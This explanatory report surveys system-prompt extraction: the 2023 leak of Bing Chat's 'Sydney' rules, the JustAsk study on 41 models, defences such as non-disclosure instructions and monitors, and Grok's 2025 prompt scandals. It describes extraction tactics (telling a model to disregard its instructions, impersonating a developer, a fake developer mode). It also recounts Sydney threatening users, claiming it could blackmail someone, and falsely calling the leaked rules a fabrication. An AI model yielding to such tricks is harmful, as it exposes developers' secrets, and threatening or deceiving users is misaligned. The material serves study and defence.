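# Who Extracts the Hidden Prompts of AI Systems, Why, and What Risks Follow

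## What a hidden prompt is, and how students read Bing Chat's in 2023

A hidden prompt is any instruction that an AI model receives but the user does not normally see. The main kind is the system prompt, which a developer puts before the user's messages to set the model's role, rules and tools. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on large language models, which are programs that continue a text one small piece at a time. The same model can answer search queries, write code or handle complaints for an airline, depending largely on its system prompt.

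People outside AI companies have been recovering hidden prompts since at least 2022, some out of curiosity and others to audit a product, learn from it, copy it or attack it. Microsoft's Bing Chat was an early case that reached the general press. Two students published the rules in its hidden prompt within two days of its launch in February 2023, and Microsoft confirmed them a few days later. By then the chatbot had begun to insult and threaten users, and readers turned to the rules for an explanation.

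### What the text contains

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes part of its system prompts. The one for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, includes many routine instructions. If a customer asks about message limits or prices, Claude is to say it doesn't know and give the address of the support site. It is to refer programmers' questions to the technical documentation. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, the programmer Flavio Copes counted about 350 words in the prompt for Claude Opus 3 in July 2024 and about 3,200 in the one for Opus 5 two years later, though the growth was uneven.

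Other companies' prompts are similar. *System Prompt Elements*, by GitHub user sanand0, compares the prompts of five major chatbots and lists 22 common elements. All five developers give the model an identity. The list also includes tool descriptions, output formats, the date the model's knowledge ends, limits on copyrighted text, political neutrality, and an instruction to keep the instructions hidden.

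The tool descriptions are often the most informative part. Simon Willison, a British programmer who collects system prompts on his blog, finds that they are usually more informative than the official documentation. When OpenAI added scheduled reminders to ChatGPT in January 2025, he got the model to print the section of its prompt that governs them. OpenAI had described the scheduling tool in plain English, chosen a standard calendar format for repeating events, and told the model to generally avoid suggesting reminders nobody had requested.

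Some prompts also hold data about people or businesses. In late 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the prompt for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location. An attacker could therefore plant instructions that took effect only for one named reader. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) warn that companies may also accidentally include proprietary guidelines, permissions and user roles in their prompts.

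Even a company that publishes its prompts may not publish all of them. In September 2026 Willison asked Claude about a rule on ending conversations that does not appear in Anthropic's published text. Claude answered that the published core comes first, followed by separate blocks for memory, web search, file creation and other features, depending on which are in use. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but readers can easily check that the rule is missing from the public page.

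### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its one operation is to estimate which token should come next. Das and colleagues write this out for a chatbot. Call the system prompt $S$, the user's query $Q$ and the reply $R$. Let $r_t$ be the token at position $t$ of the reply, and $r_{<t}$ the part of the reply that comes before it. Then

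$$P(R \mid S, Q) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid S, Q, r_{<t}).$$

The formula means that the model picks each token of the reply based on everything before it, in a single sequence that contains both the developer's text and the user's text. Nothing in the formula marks $S$ as secret or prevents $R$ from being a copy of it. The ideal attack is a query that makes the reply equal the system prompt with probability 1.

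Engineers removed the same fault from older technologies. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. AT&T ended this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Database programmers have a similar fix, a form of query in which the database can never read a user's input as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that language models will get one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, it writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that the weakness may therefore never go away entirely.

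Developers have some defenses. They mark where the system prompt ends, and OpenAI trains its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's. But the marks are tokens in the same stream as the text they separate, and the ranking is a tendency learned in training, which can fail on wording the training did not cover.

In computer security, prompt injection is input that a model treats as instructions although its developer did not intend it to. A jailbreak is input that makes a model break its own safety rules. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a jailbreak as presenting a harmful request as harmless, and prompt injection as presenting the user's text as the system's. The survey classifies prompt leaking as injection. Many extractions do work that way, but not all do. Willison got ChatGPT's scheduling instructions by asking for them and insisting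 on the raw text.

### Three routes to the text

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its hidden prompt, word for word or in substance. A user can tell the model that its earlier instructions no longer apply, pose as someone with authority over the system, or disguise the request as an innocent task such as translation or proofreading. Academics have since measured how often such attempts work on dozens of models. Because the model writes the answer, it may make up some or all of the prompt.

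Prompt reconstruction means inferring a hidden prompt from a system's ordinary answers, without asking for it. If a chatbot will write a limerick about a plumber but repeatedly declines to write one about a president, an observer can guess that its hidden prompt contains a rule about politicians. The guess captures the gist of the rule but not its wording, and it may be wrong, because the model could have learned this reluctance in training instead. Researchers have trained separate models to make such guesses.

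Exposure occurs when a hidden prompt becomes readable through a web page, software package or bug, without anyone questioning the model. In February 2025 Willison searched the files of Windsurf, a code editor installed on his computer, and found a prompt telling the model to play an "expert coder who desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment". The text could not be a hallucination, because it was in the company's own software. A Windsurf engineer then said that the prompt was for research and that the company did not use it in the product. Exposure therefore shows that a company wrote a text, but not necessarily that any customer's model received it.

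### Bing Chat, February 2023

People had been extracting hidden prompts for a few months when Microsoft launched Bing Chat. In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would ignore its developer's instructions if a user's message told it to. Willison named this "prompt injection", and the blogger Shawn Wang used it to expose the prompts of Notion's writing assistant. That November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) gave the first academic description of extraction, which it called "prompt leaking". It also described "goal hijacking", in which an attacker makes a model drop its task for another. In tests on 35 sample applications built on GPT-3, the best leaking attack worked 23.6% of the time and the best hijacking attack 58.6%.

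Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. Kevin Liu, a Stanford undergraduate on leave to work at an AI start-up, set out to find its instructions. "I just assumed it had some sort of prompt," he said in Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023). He told the chatbot to disregard its instructions and asked about the text that preceded the conversation. The reply included the chatbot's codename, Sydney. When he asked further, the chatbot answered that it could not disclose "the internal alias 'Sydney'". Liu kept asking until he had a list of rules, and posted screenshots on Twitter.

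Liu then read the prompt again, getting past a filter that Microsoft or OpenAI had apparently added to block his approach, according to Forbes' *Hacker Reveals Microsoft’s New AI-Powered Bing Chat Search Secrets*. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* describes another of his methods, persuading the model that it was running in a special developer mode. This revealed further internal details, such as possible output formats.

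TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reports that Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany and former Tesla intern, obtained Bing Chat's codename and a list of its rules on February 9, 2023, by posing as an OpenAI developer.

The rules were mostly mild. Microsoft told the model that it was the chat mode of Bing search, that it should call itself "Bing Search", and that it should not disclose the name Sydney. Its answers were supposed to be informative, visual, logical, actionable, positive, interesting and entertaining. Microsoft also told it not to produce anything that might infringe the copyright in books or songs, and not to write jokes, poems or stories "for influential politicians, activists or state heads". That last rule surprised Liu the most. The extract that Willison (2023) posted on February 9 ends with an instruction to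 decline if a user asked to see or change the rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

### How anyone knew the rules were real

The Decoder cautioned at the time that the whole list might be hallucinated or out of date. Liu's best answer was that the model seemed to recite similar text each time, which makes a one-off invention unlikely. Von Hagen's result, obtained by a different approach, makes it even less likely. But both men were questioning the same model, and a model can be consistently wrong. Bing Chat could also search the web, so once Liu's screenshots and the news reports were online, the chatbot might in principle have been repeating Liu's published text in later "extractions".

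A Business Insider reporter tried to repeat the experiment by putting Liu's exact questions to Bing, but got different answers. The chatbot linked to an article on Liu's findings and suggested that the published prompt "could be a hallucination or a fabrication by the website". That suggestion was false, and the chatbot had been instructed to keep its rules secret, so its own statements about the prompt were poor evidence.

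A Microsoft spokesperson first told Business Insider only that Sydney was an internal codename for an earlier chat feature that the company was phasing out. On February 14, Tom Warren reported in The Verge article *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules* that Microsoft acknowledged the rules as genuine and described them as part of an evolving list of controls. The technology site BGR also reported that Microsoft had confirmed them. The press reports do not describe Microsoft comparing the screenshots with the original line by line, and because the list was evolving, the students had captured one version of it.

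Readers can also draw wrong conclusions from a genuine prompt. Sydney's prompt gave 2021 as the end of its built-in knowledge, and The Decoder inferred that Bing ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, whose knowledge ended in the same year. Bing actually ran on an early version of GPT-4.

Microsoft immediately blocked Liu's first method. Liu told Business Insider he was surprised at the lack of special defences against "the most obvious of prompt leakage attacks".

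### What the rules explained about Sydney's behaviour

On February 14 von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him. It correctly listed personal details he had made public, then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Willison's later list of reports in *Notes from Bing Chat* includes one from the same day in which the chatbot turned hostile after a user showed it an article about the leak. TIME collected other cases in which the chatbot claimed to have spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, and told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and expose him. Willison also reproduced an exchange in which a user asked about showings of the second *Avatar* film. Bing told him that the film, due in December 2022, was not out yet, while giving the current date as February 12, 2023.

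The rules explain some of this. Bing was told to keep its codename and instructions confidential, and its search engine could find von Hagen's posts. Together, these could have led it to describe him as a threat to confidentiality. Its knowledge ended in 2021, which explains its outdated facts about films. Business Insider also suggested that the rules might be why Bing would not write a song about layoffs in Beyoncé's voice.

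The published rules do not explain the hostility itself. Microsoft had asked for positive and entertaining answers, and none of the rules called for threats, jealousy or declarations of love. The hostility also predated the launch. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, as its spokesperson acknowledged in a report by Fortune (2023), and a user there had complained about hostile replies in November 2022. That version presumably had a prompt too, which may have differed from the one Liu extracted, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the earlier complaint suggests that the hostility came more from the model and its training than from any line in the February prompt.

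Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying that sessions of 15 or more questions could derail the chatbot. An essay in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, compares the chatbot to an improvising actor who accepts whatever premise a partner supplies and builds on it. In Roose's conversation, Microsoft's rules set the opening scene, and two hours of his questions supplied the rest. On this view, the rules matter less the longer the user talks, which fits Microsoft's explanation fairly well. It fits von Hagen's case less well, because he had asked the chatbot only what it knew about him.

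Based on its own diagnosis, the company capped conversations at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. *AI Roundup 003* (2023) quotes the notice announcing these limits. The company later raised the session limit to 30. It also rewrote the hidden prompt, whose "permanent" rules had lasted about ten days, and told the model to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss its own sentience.

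### Who extracts prompts, and for what

Liu mainly wanted to see how the product worked. Others have had more specific uses in mind. In January 2025 Rehberger obtained the prompt for Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its owner's behalf. The prompt showed that one of OpenAI's defences against malicious web pages was a written order to ignore any instructions on the screen. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares successive versions of Claude's prompt to work out the design decisions behind the product. Attackers read the same text to find weak points. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025), a risk assessment of AI systems in education, rates prompt leakage as a danger chiefly because it makes other attacks easier.

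| Who | What they want from the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | To see which safeguards rest on written instructions alone | Rehberger and OpenAI's Operator |
| Bias auditors | To check whether a company has tilted its chatbot's answers | Grok in 2025 |
| Academics | To measure how often extraction works and which defences hold | Perez and Ribeiro; Das and colleagues |
| Developers | To learn how others write prompts and design products | Breunig |
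| Competitors | To copy instructions that a rival paid to develop | The dispute between OpenEvidence, a medical search company, and its rivals |
| Attackers | To find the rules and tools that a further attack must get around | The risk that *Securing Educational LLMs* describes |

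## An academic test on 41 models, and whether the recovered text is real

Kevin Liu questioned a single chatbot, and Microsoft confirmed a few days later that the rules he obtained were genuine. Academics who question dozens of models rarely get such confirmation, so they need another way to tell a real prompt from an invented one. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in January 2026 and was last revised in June, relied mainly on whether a model gives similar answers each time. The study tested an automated questioner called JustAsk on 41 commercial models and reported success on all of them. However, much of the recovered text may be the models' descriptions of how they usually behave rather than their actual prompts.

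### How JustAsk chooses its questions

The project began with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a main agent hands tasks to several subagents, each with its own system prompt. The researchers asked the main agent for its system prompt and got it. The subagents refused at first, so the researchers told the main agent to try persuasion, and it obtained their prompts. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

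JustAsk automates this. It is a coding agent with 28 strategies that the researchers wrote by hand. Half need one message, and the rest take several turns. Of the 28, 13 put the request in an unusual form that a model's safety training may not have covered. The other 15 apply social pressure, so that the model's training to be helpful works against any instruction to keep a secret.

The strategies never change. The program learns only which one to try next on a particular target, using a standard formula for choosing among options whose odds are unknown:

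$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar r_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar r_s$ is the share of attempts with strategy $s$ that have worked, $n_s$ is the number of those attempts, $N$ is the number of attempts with all strategies, and $c$ is a constant, which the researchers set to $\sqrt 2$. The first term favours strategies that have worked, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. Suppose after ten attempts one strategy has worked three times out of five. It scores 0.6 + 0.96 = 1.56. Another strategy, which failed the only time the program used it, scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the program chooses it over the first. The program makes at most 20 attempts on each target.

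This machinery was mostly unnecessary in the main test. The researchers report that a single request to describe themselves was enough for 33 of the 41 models. The other eight, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took a longer conversation. The average was 4.8 turns for the 12 closed models, which are available only as a service, 2.4 for the 23 models with downloadable weights, and 1.3 for the six community fine-tunes, which are existing models retrained by outsiders.

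Few of the recovered texts were prompts in the ordinary sense. Most (68%) gave the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest. Another 29% contained detailed rules and priorities. Only Grok, which accounts for 2% of the recoveries, produced its text word for word.

### The consistency score

Success in this study means a consistency score of at least 0.7. To compute it, the researchers pass each recovered text through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers (3,072 of them here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The semantic similarity of texts $A$ and $B$ is then the cosine of the angle between their lists $e_A$ and $e_B$:

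$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{e_A \cdot e_B}{\lVert e_A\rVert\,\lVert e_B\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.

For each model, the researchers compare two answers to the same strategy and also compare answers to different strategies. GPT-5.2-codex, OpenAI's programming model, scored 0.846 for the same strategy and 0.809 across different ones. The average is 0.828, so the extraction counts as a success.

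The claim of 41 out of 41 depends heavily on the score threshold for success, which Zheng and colleagues set at 0.7 after looking at how the scores of successful and failed attempts were distributed. The success rate drops to 90.2% at a threshold of 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% at 0.85, a threshold GPT-5.2-codex would miss. The records behind the scores are also a little unclear, because an appendix caption gives the number of models with a recorded same-strategy score as two, while its table lists one for all 41.

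### Agreement without a prompt

A model's repeated answers can agree even when they don't come from its system prompt. In the paper's worked example, an imaginary Model X responds to one strategy by describing itself as helpful, harmless and honest and declining harmful requests. Under another, it emphasises helpfulness, safety and truthfulness and refuses to assist with illegal activities. The two answers score 0.891, which the researchers count as a successful extraction with high confidence. But most commercial chatbots could give both answers without a system prompt, because they are trained to behave this way. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that, for models without a public prompt, the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

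Some of the 41 models may have had no vendor's prompt to reveal. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models from many companies. Software that calls a model this way can supply its own system prompt, as Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) did through the same gateway in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, described below. A provider may still add hidden text, and Grok's answer suggests that xAI did, but Zheng and colleagues do not establish which of the other models had any.

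Companies' chat apps are a better place to look for hidden prompts. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports prompts taken from the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and finds that they open with cues to the model's identity. It calls the Gemini text "an approximation". A model whose prompt opens this way should be able to name its developer. Yet 11 of the 41 models in the JustAsk study named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never gave the right one. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the strategy, but still passed the consistency check with a score of 0.770.

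Zheng and colleagues attribute these answers to training data that included the output of other companies' models. That is plausible, but it also implies that the answers came from training and that there was no system prompt to correct them.

For two of the hardest targets, it is unclear whether the recovered text is real. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document it could quote. At the end of an 11-turn conversation, GPT-5.2-codex wrote a system prompt template that the conversation had presented as fictional. The researchers think the template mirrors the real prompt, but they didn't have the real prompt to compare it with.

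Models do invent answers when a request leaves them little room to decline. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that the material could not answer, such as the mood of replies to a post when the replies were not visible. When it could write freely, GPT-5.5 admitted 98% of the time that it had no reply data. When a form required an entry, it invented one in all 40 trials. Ten of the 13 models always did so. The experiment did not involve system prompts, but some of JustAsk's strategies also ask for structured output, and a model with nothing to disclose might fill in the structure anyway.

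A developer can also plant a false prompt. *PSM* (2025), a study of defences, includes a decoy that casts the model as a superhero out to save the world. If a model recited this decoy every time, it would get an excellent consistency score even though the recovered text was false.

### Checks against a known text

The evidence for JustAsk is much stronger where the researchers could compare the recovered text with a known prompt. xAI had published Grok's prompt, and the text that JustAsk recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to it. The recovered text included the prompt's markup and details about xAI's subscriptions, which a model would be unlikely to guess.

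Claude Code provides a second good check. Its software package contains the prompts, and outsiders had already unpacked them, so JustAsk's results can be compared with an independent source, which Liu lacked in 2023. JustAsk's version of the prompt for the file-exploring subagent scored 0.94 against the unpacked version. The two differ in wording, but both forbid the agent to create, change or delete files.

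The researchers then tried five working products:

| Product | Similarity to the reference prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.872 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.680 |
| Codex CLI | 0.671 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.703 |

Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open-source, so anyone can read their prompts. The other three products are closed-source, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain where they got their reference texts. Only Gemini CLI reaches 0.7, the threshold for agreement in the main test. That threshold measured something different there, but the other four products' lower scores suggest that the recoveries missed a good deal.

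Zheng and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real prompt as conversations went on. (The match with the Claude Code figure is a coincidence.) This is decent evidence that steadier answers tend to be more accurate when a model has a prompt. But two scores can be correlated without being equal, and the result doesn't apply to a model without a prompt.

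The paper's remaining argument is that the recovered texts have the structure that earlier research would predict, and it reports that 91% contain explicit statements of priority. However, its full results table marks such statements for only 12 of the 41 models. Even a higher figure would prove little, because a model that invents a system prompt will probably imitate the usual structure.

There is some reason for caution about a similarity of 0.7, because a text can be on the right subject and still lack the content anyone would want from it. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored extracted prompts both for overall similarity and for the share of key terms recovered, such as tool names and specific constraints. In one test on an agent that operates a mobile phone, an older method reached a similarity of 74 out of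 100 without recovering a single key term. Scores based on matching individual words can be even less reliable. When Li and colleagues reversed an instruction to read a user's calendar, so that the agent had to refuse, the reversed version still scored 96.72 out of 100 on one such measure. JustAsk compares whole texts with a different embedding model, so neither figure applies directly to its scores.

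Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem by putting a random 16-character code in the system prompt and telling the model to protect it. They then had an AI agent, directed by a researcher, try to extract the code. Only an exact copy counted, and no model could guess the code, so every success was real. Of 363 models on OpenRouter in October 2026, 296 revealed the code, 50 did not, and 17 were unusable for the test.

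Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-codex were among the models that leaked, so at least two of the models JustAsk targeted can be made to disclose hidden text when they have some. The 50 that did not leak included newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. In the last round of attempts, roughly 2,700 conversations produced one further success. Serpa and colleagues stress that a failed attack does not prove a model secure. A model might also withhold a code it was told to protect but paraphrase the rest of its prompt. Still, given this result, Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that secrecy "is not achievable with current technology" is too sweeping.

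Nobody can plant a code in a product already on the market, so the best available method for these products combines several kinds of evidence. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the recovered text was genuine. Otherwise they sent the same query ten times, required consistent content in at least seven replies, and had two researchers review the logs separately. By this standard, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked. The second method still relies on agreement, so a decoy could pass for the real prompt. But these applications run on instructions that developers wrote for them, so the researchers at least knew there was a prompt to find.

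### What defences achieve

The simplest defence is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models, using system prompts they had written. Without any defence, the average similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt was 0.719. A one-sentence instruction lowered it by 6.0%, to 0.676, though Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the instruction. A warning of about 2,500 characters, which described the attack strategies and supplied a refusal, lowered the average to 0.587, 18.4% below the average without a defence.

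Das and colleagues got a very different result in 2025. A similar instruction cut successful extractions from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to zero, though it did little to protect Google's smaller Gemma-2. The results differ partly because Das and colleagues counted an extraction as successful only at a similarity of 0.9 or more. Zheng and colleagues' average recovery would have fallen below that threshold even without a defence. An instruction may well stop a model from copying out its prompt without stopping it from describing the contents.

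Li and colleagues measured both effects in one experiment on GPT-4o. With a non-disclosure instruction in place, their best attack's output was about 10% less similar to the real prompt, but it recovered about 70% fewer of the key terms.

| Study | What it measured | No defence | Instruction not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Average similarity, four models | 0.719 | 0.676 |
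| Li and colleagues | Average similarity, GPT-4o | 0.814 | 0.726 |
| Li and colleagues | Key terms recovered, GPT-4o | 49.9% | 14.6% |
| Das and colleagues | Near-copies, GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% |
| Das and colleagues | Near-copies, Gemma-2 | 68–89% | 65–75% |

So the 6.0% probably understates what a short instruction can do. JustAsk adds to the problem by building its "real" prompts from the identities and guidelines extracted earlier, which include general commitments to helpfulness, safety and honesty. A model that disclosed nothing and only described its ordinary behaviour could still score well against such a prompt. Zheng and colleagues point out that every model stayed above 0.5 even with the long warning, but they give no score for a generic self-description, so readers cannot tell how much of that 0.5 is leakage.

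Even so, a defensive instruction is not dependable. About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found contained one, as did every prompt that Serpa and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside three small open models. As a model writes each token, it gives more weight to some parts of the preceding text than to others. In successful attacks, the models gave most of this weight to the attacker's request, starting with the first token of the reply, and the defensive instruction had little influence.

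Stronger defences don't rely on the wording of the prompt, and they tend to have drawbacks. The most consistent one that Das and colleagues tried was a filter that blocks any reply containing a long enough piece of the prompt. It kept the rate of near-copies below 5% in most tests, but the rate reached 32% on one set of very short prompts. Because the filter looks for matching words, it would also miss a paraphrase.

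Yang and colleagues compared seven defences, including decoys. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, the decoy hardly interfered with normal use, but the leakage score was still 6.20 on a scale from 1 to 10. Replacing the written prompt with numerical vectors cut leakage to 1.11, but the rating for useful answers was 4.36, compared with 7.21 for the decoy. Their own method keeps the written prompt and adds trained vectors after the defensive instruction to draw the model's attention back to that instruction. They report that it protects about as well as the strongest rivals, with over 33% better usability. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers who rent a model through an API cannot install it on their own.

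Another approach is to monitor the conversation. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a monitor that checks each message and also looks for patterns across a user's messages, since a patient attacker can make each one look innocent. Against two automated attacks that adapt to the replies, it kept the rate of exact prompt copies between 0% and 1%. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless traffic, which could annoy many customers of a busy service. It would also miss a pattern that an attacker spread over several accounts.

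### The argument over publishing the tool

Zheng and colleagues released JustAsk's code and data, and their appendix gives sample wording for all 28 strategies. They argue that defenders cannot prepare for attacks they have never seen, and that companies should treat their system prompts as public and put real safeguards elsewhere. They add that their methods need only ordinary customer access, and that their contribution is "systematization and efficiency".

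The objection is that attackers with many targets lack efficiency, which JustAsk could give them. The researchers describe extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks, and a free program that picks its own strategies lowers the skill required, though how much is less clear. On six models, the full version of JustAsk recovered text that was on average about 10.6% closer to the real prompt than what the same agent recovered without the list of strategies, but it did worse on one of the six. Since most of the 41 models answered a single plain request, the tool probably gives an attacker a modest advantage, mainly against better-defended targets.

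The researchers could have warned defenders without publishing a finished tool with sample wording, though, and their ethics statement doesn't name any company they alerted first. Yang and colleagues reported their confirmed cases to all six platforms before publishing, wrote to 368 developers and withheld the recovered prompts. Some developers then removed personal information from their prompts or cancelled leaked passwords and keys.

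## Grok in 2025: auditing a chatbot for political bias

Zheng and colleagues could check the prompt they recovered from Grok because xAI had published it. The company began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the second of three political scandals in six months. Grok answers questions in its own app and on X, Elon Musk's social network, where it replies publicly when users tag it under a post. It was easy to audit because anyone could see its strange answers on X and it would usually repeat its instructions when asked.

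Each time, people checked the prompt to find out what had biased the answers. In February they found an explicit political instruction. In July they found a suspicious line, but xAI then blamed other lines.

### February: a rule about Musk and Trump

About a week after Grok 3's release, users asked it who spread the most misinformation. With the "Think" setting on, Grok displays the reasoning it writes before it answers, and that reasoning included a reference to an explicit instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, as it reported in *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025). An X user known as Wyatt Walls then posted screenshots of the prompt text, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", VentureBeat reported in *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized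 for blocking sources*. In Walls's post, which the Latin Times reproduced, the instruction appears in the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change on February 23. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee made it without asking anyone, and that this employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. By that Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump in its answer again.

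The evidence in this case is very good. Grok's reasoning, Walls's screenshots and the company's admission all agree, and the behaviour stopped when the instruction was removed. Only the account of how the instruction was added relies on Babuschkin's word alone.

He also thought the episode reflected well on xAI. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote, adding that he was glad the company kept its prompts open. That openness did help, because a company that hid its prompt could have denied what happened. But "open" then meant only that xAI did not stop Grok from showing its instructions, and one employee had been able to rewrite them without a review.

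### May: a change that xAI described but did not show

On May 14 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, animals and taxes. When a user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok wrote about attacks on white farmers and did not mention baseball. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that Musk and Trump were promoting the genocide claim around the same time, and that there is no evidence of South Africa organising such killings.

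xAI gave its explanation two days later. Someone had modified the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to the company's post in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The statement, quoted at length by IT-Online, called the change unauthorised and said that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not disclose the wording or who was responsible.

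The only version of the prompt text came from Grok. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok told users its prompt required it to accept the genocide narrative as real and to work it into unrelated answers. This wording closely fits Grok's behaviour, but Grok may have made it up, so xAI's vaguer statement is better evidence.

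The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to invite comments on every change. It also promised a team to watch for incidents around the clock, and checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the May change got around an existing review process.

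That same week, Grok told a user it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI did not make clear whether the unauthorised change caused this, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Another possible cause is the newly published prompt, which *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports contains the line "You are extremely skeptical". Grok may have applied this general instruction to a subject where it does harm. The shared word is suggestive, but settling the matter would require running the same question with that line removed.

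### July: the published line and the lines xAI blamed

Musk announced on July 4 that his team had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the next few days, two new instructions appeared on GitHub. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and it was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This time users could read the instructions without extracting them, and they accused xAI of tilting Grok to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

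On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily took the bot offline, and removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt. Bluesky user Aaron Reichlin-Melnick was among those who pointed out the removal, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. The line about biased media was still in the prompt when eWeek checked.

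xAI added a line in favour of political incorrectness to Grok's instructions, then removed it after the chatbot praised Hitler. The line appeared to be the cause, but a few days later xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The company said the update had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It also said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

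To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour went away. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI identified. In them, xAI told Grok to be blunt and not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to write replies that sounded human and kept people engaged. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

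Willison then searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison concluded that xAI's manual updates to the GitHub files were clearly inadequate, and suggested using software to publish each prompt as it went live. Readers who had checked GitHub since May would therefore have missed a line that xAI considered a main cause.

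Auditors might have missed the other instructions even with the full text. An auditor looking for political bias would flag the line about offending people, but probably not an instruction to match the tone of a post. That instruction has no political content, and it became dangerous only when the post was hateful.

Some evidence supports xAI's account. Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, had the same line about politically incorrect claims in its prompt, and MediaPost, in *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, found the line still in the published file after a further round of fixes. If that line had been enough to produce the July 8 posts, Grok 4 should have produced many more like them. But Grok 4 was a different model, and only xAI could run the experiment that would settle the question.

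### Grok 4 and the search for Musk's opinions

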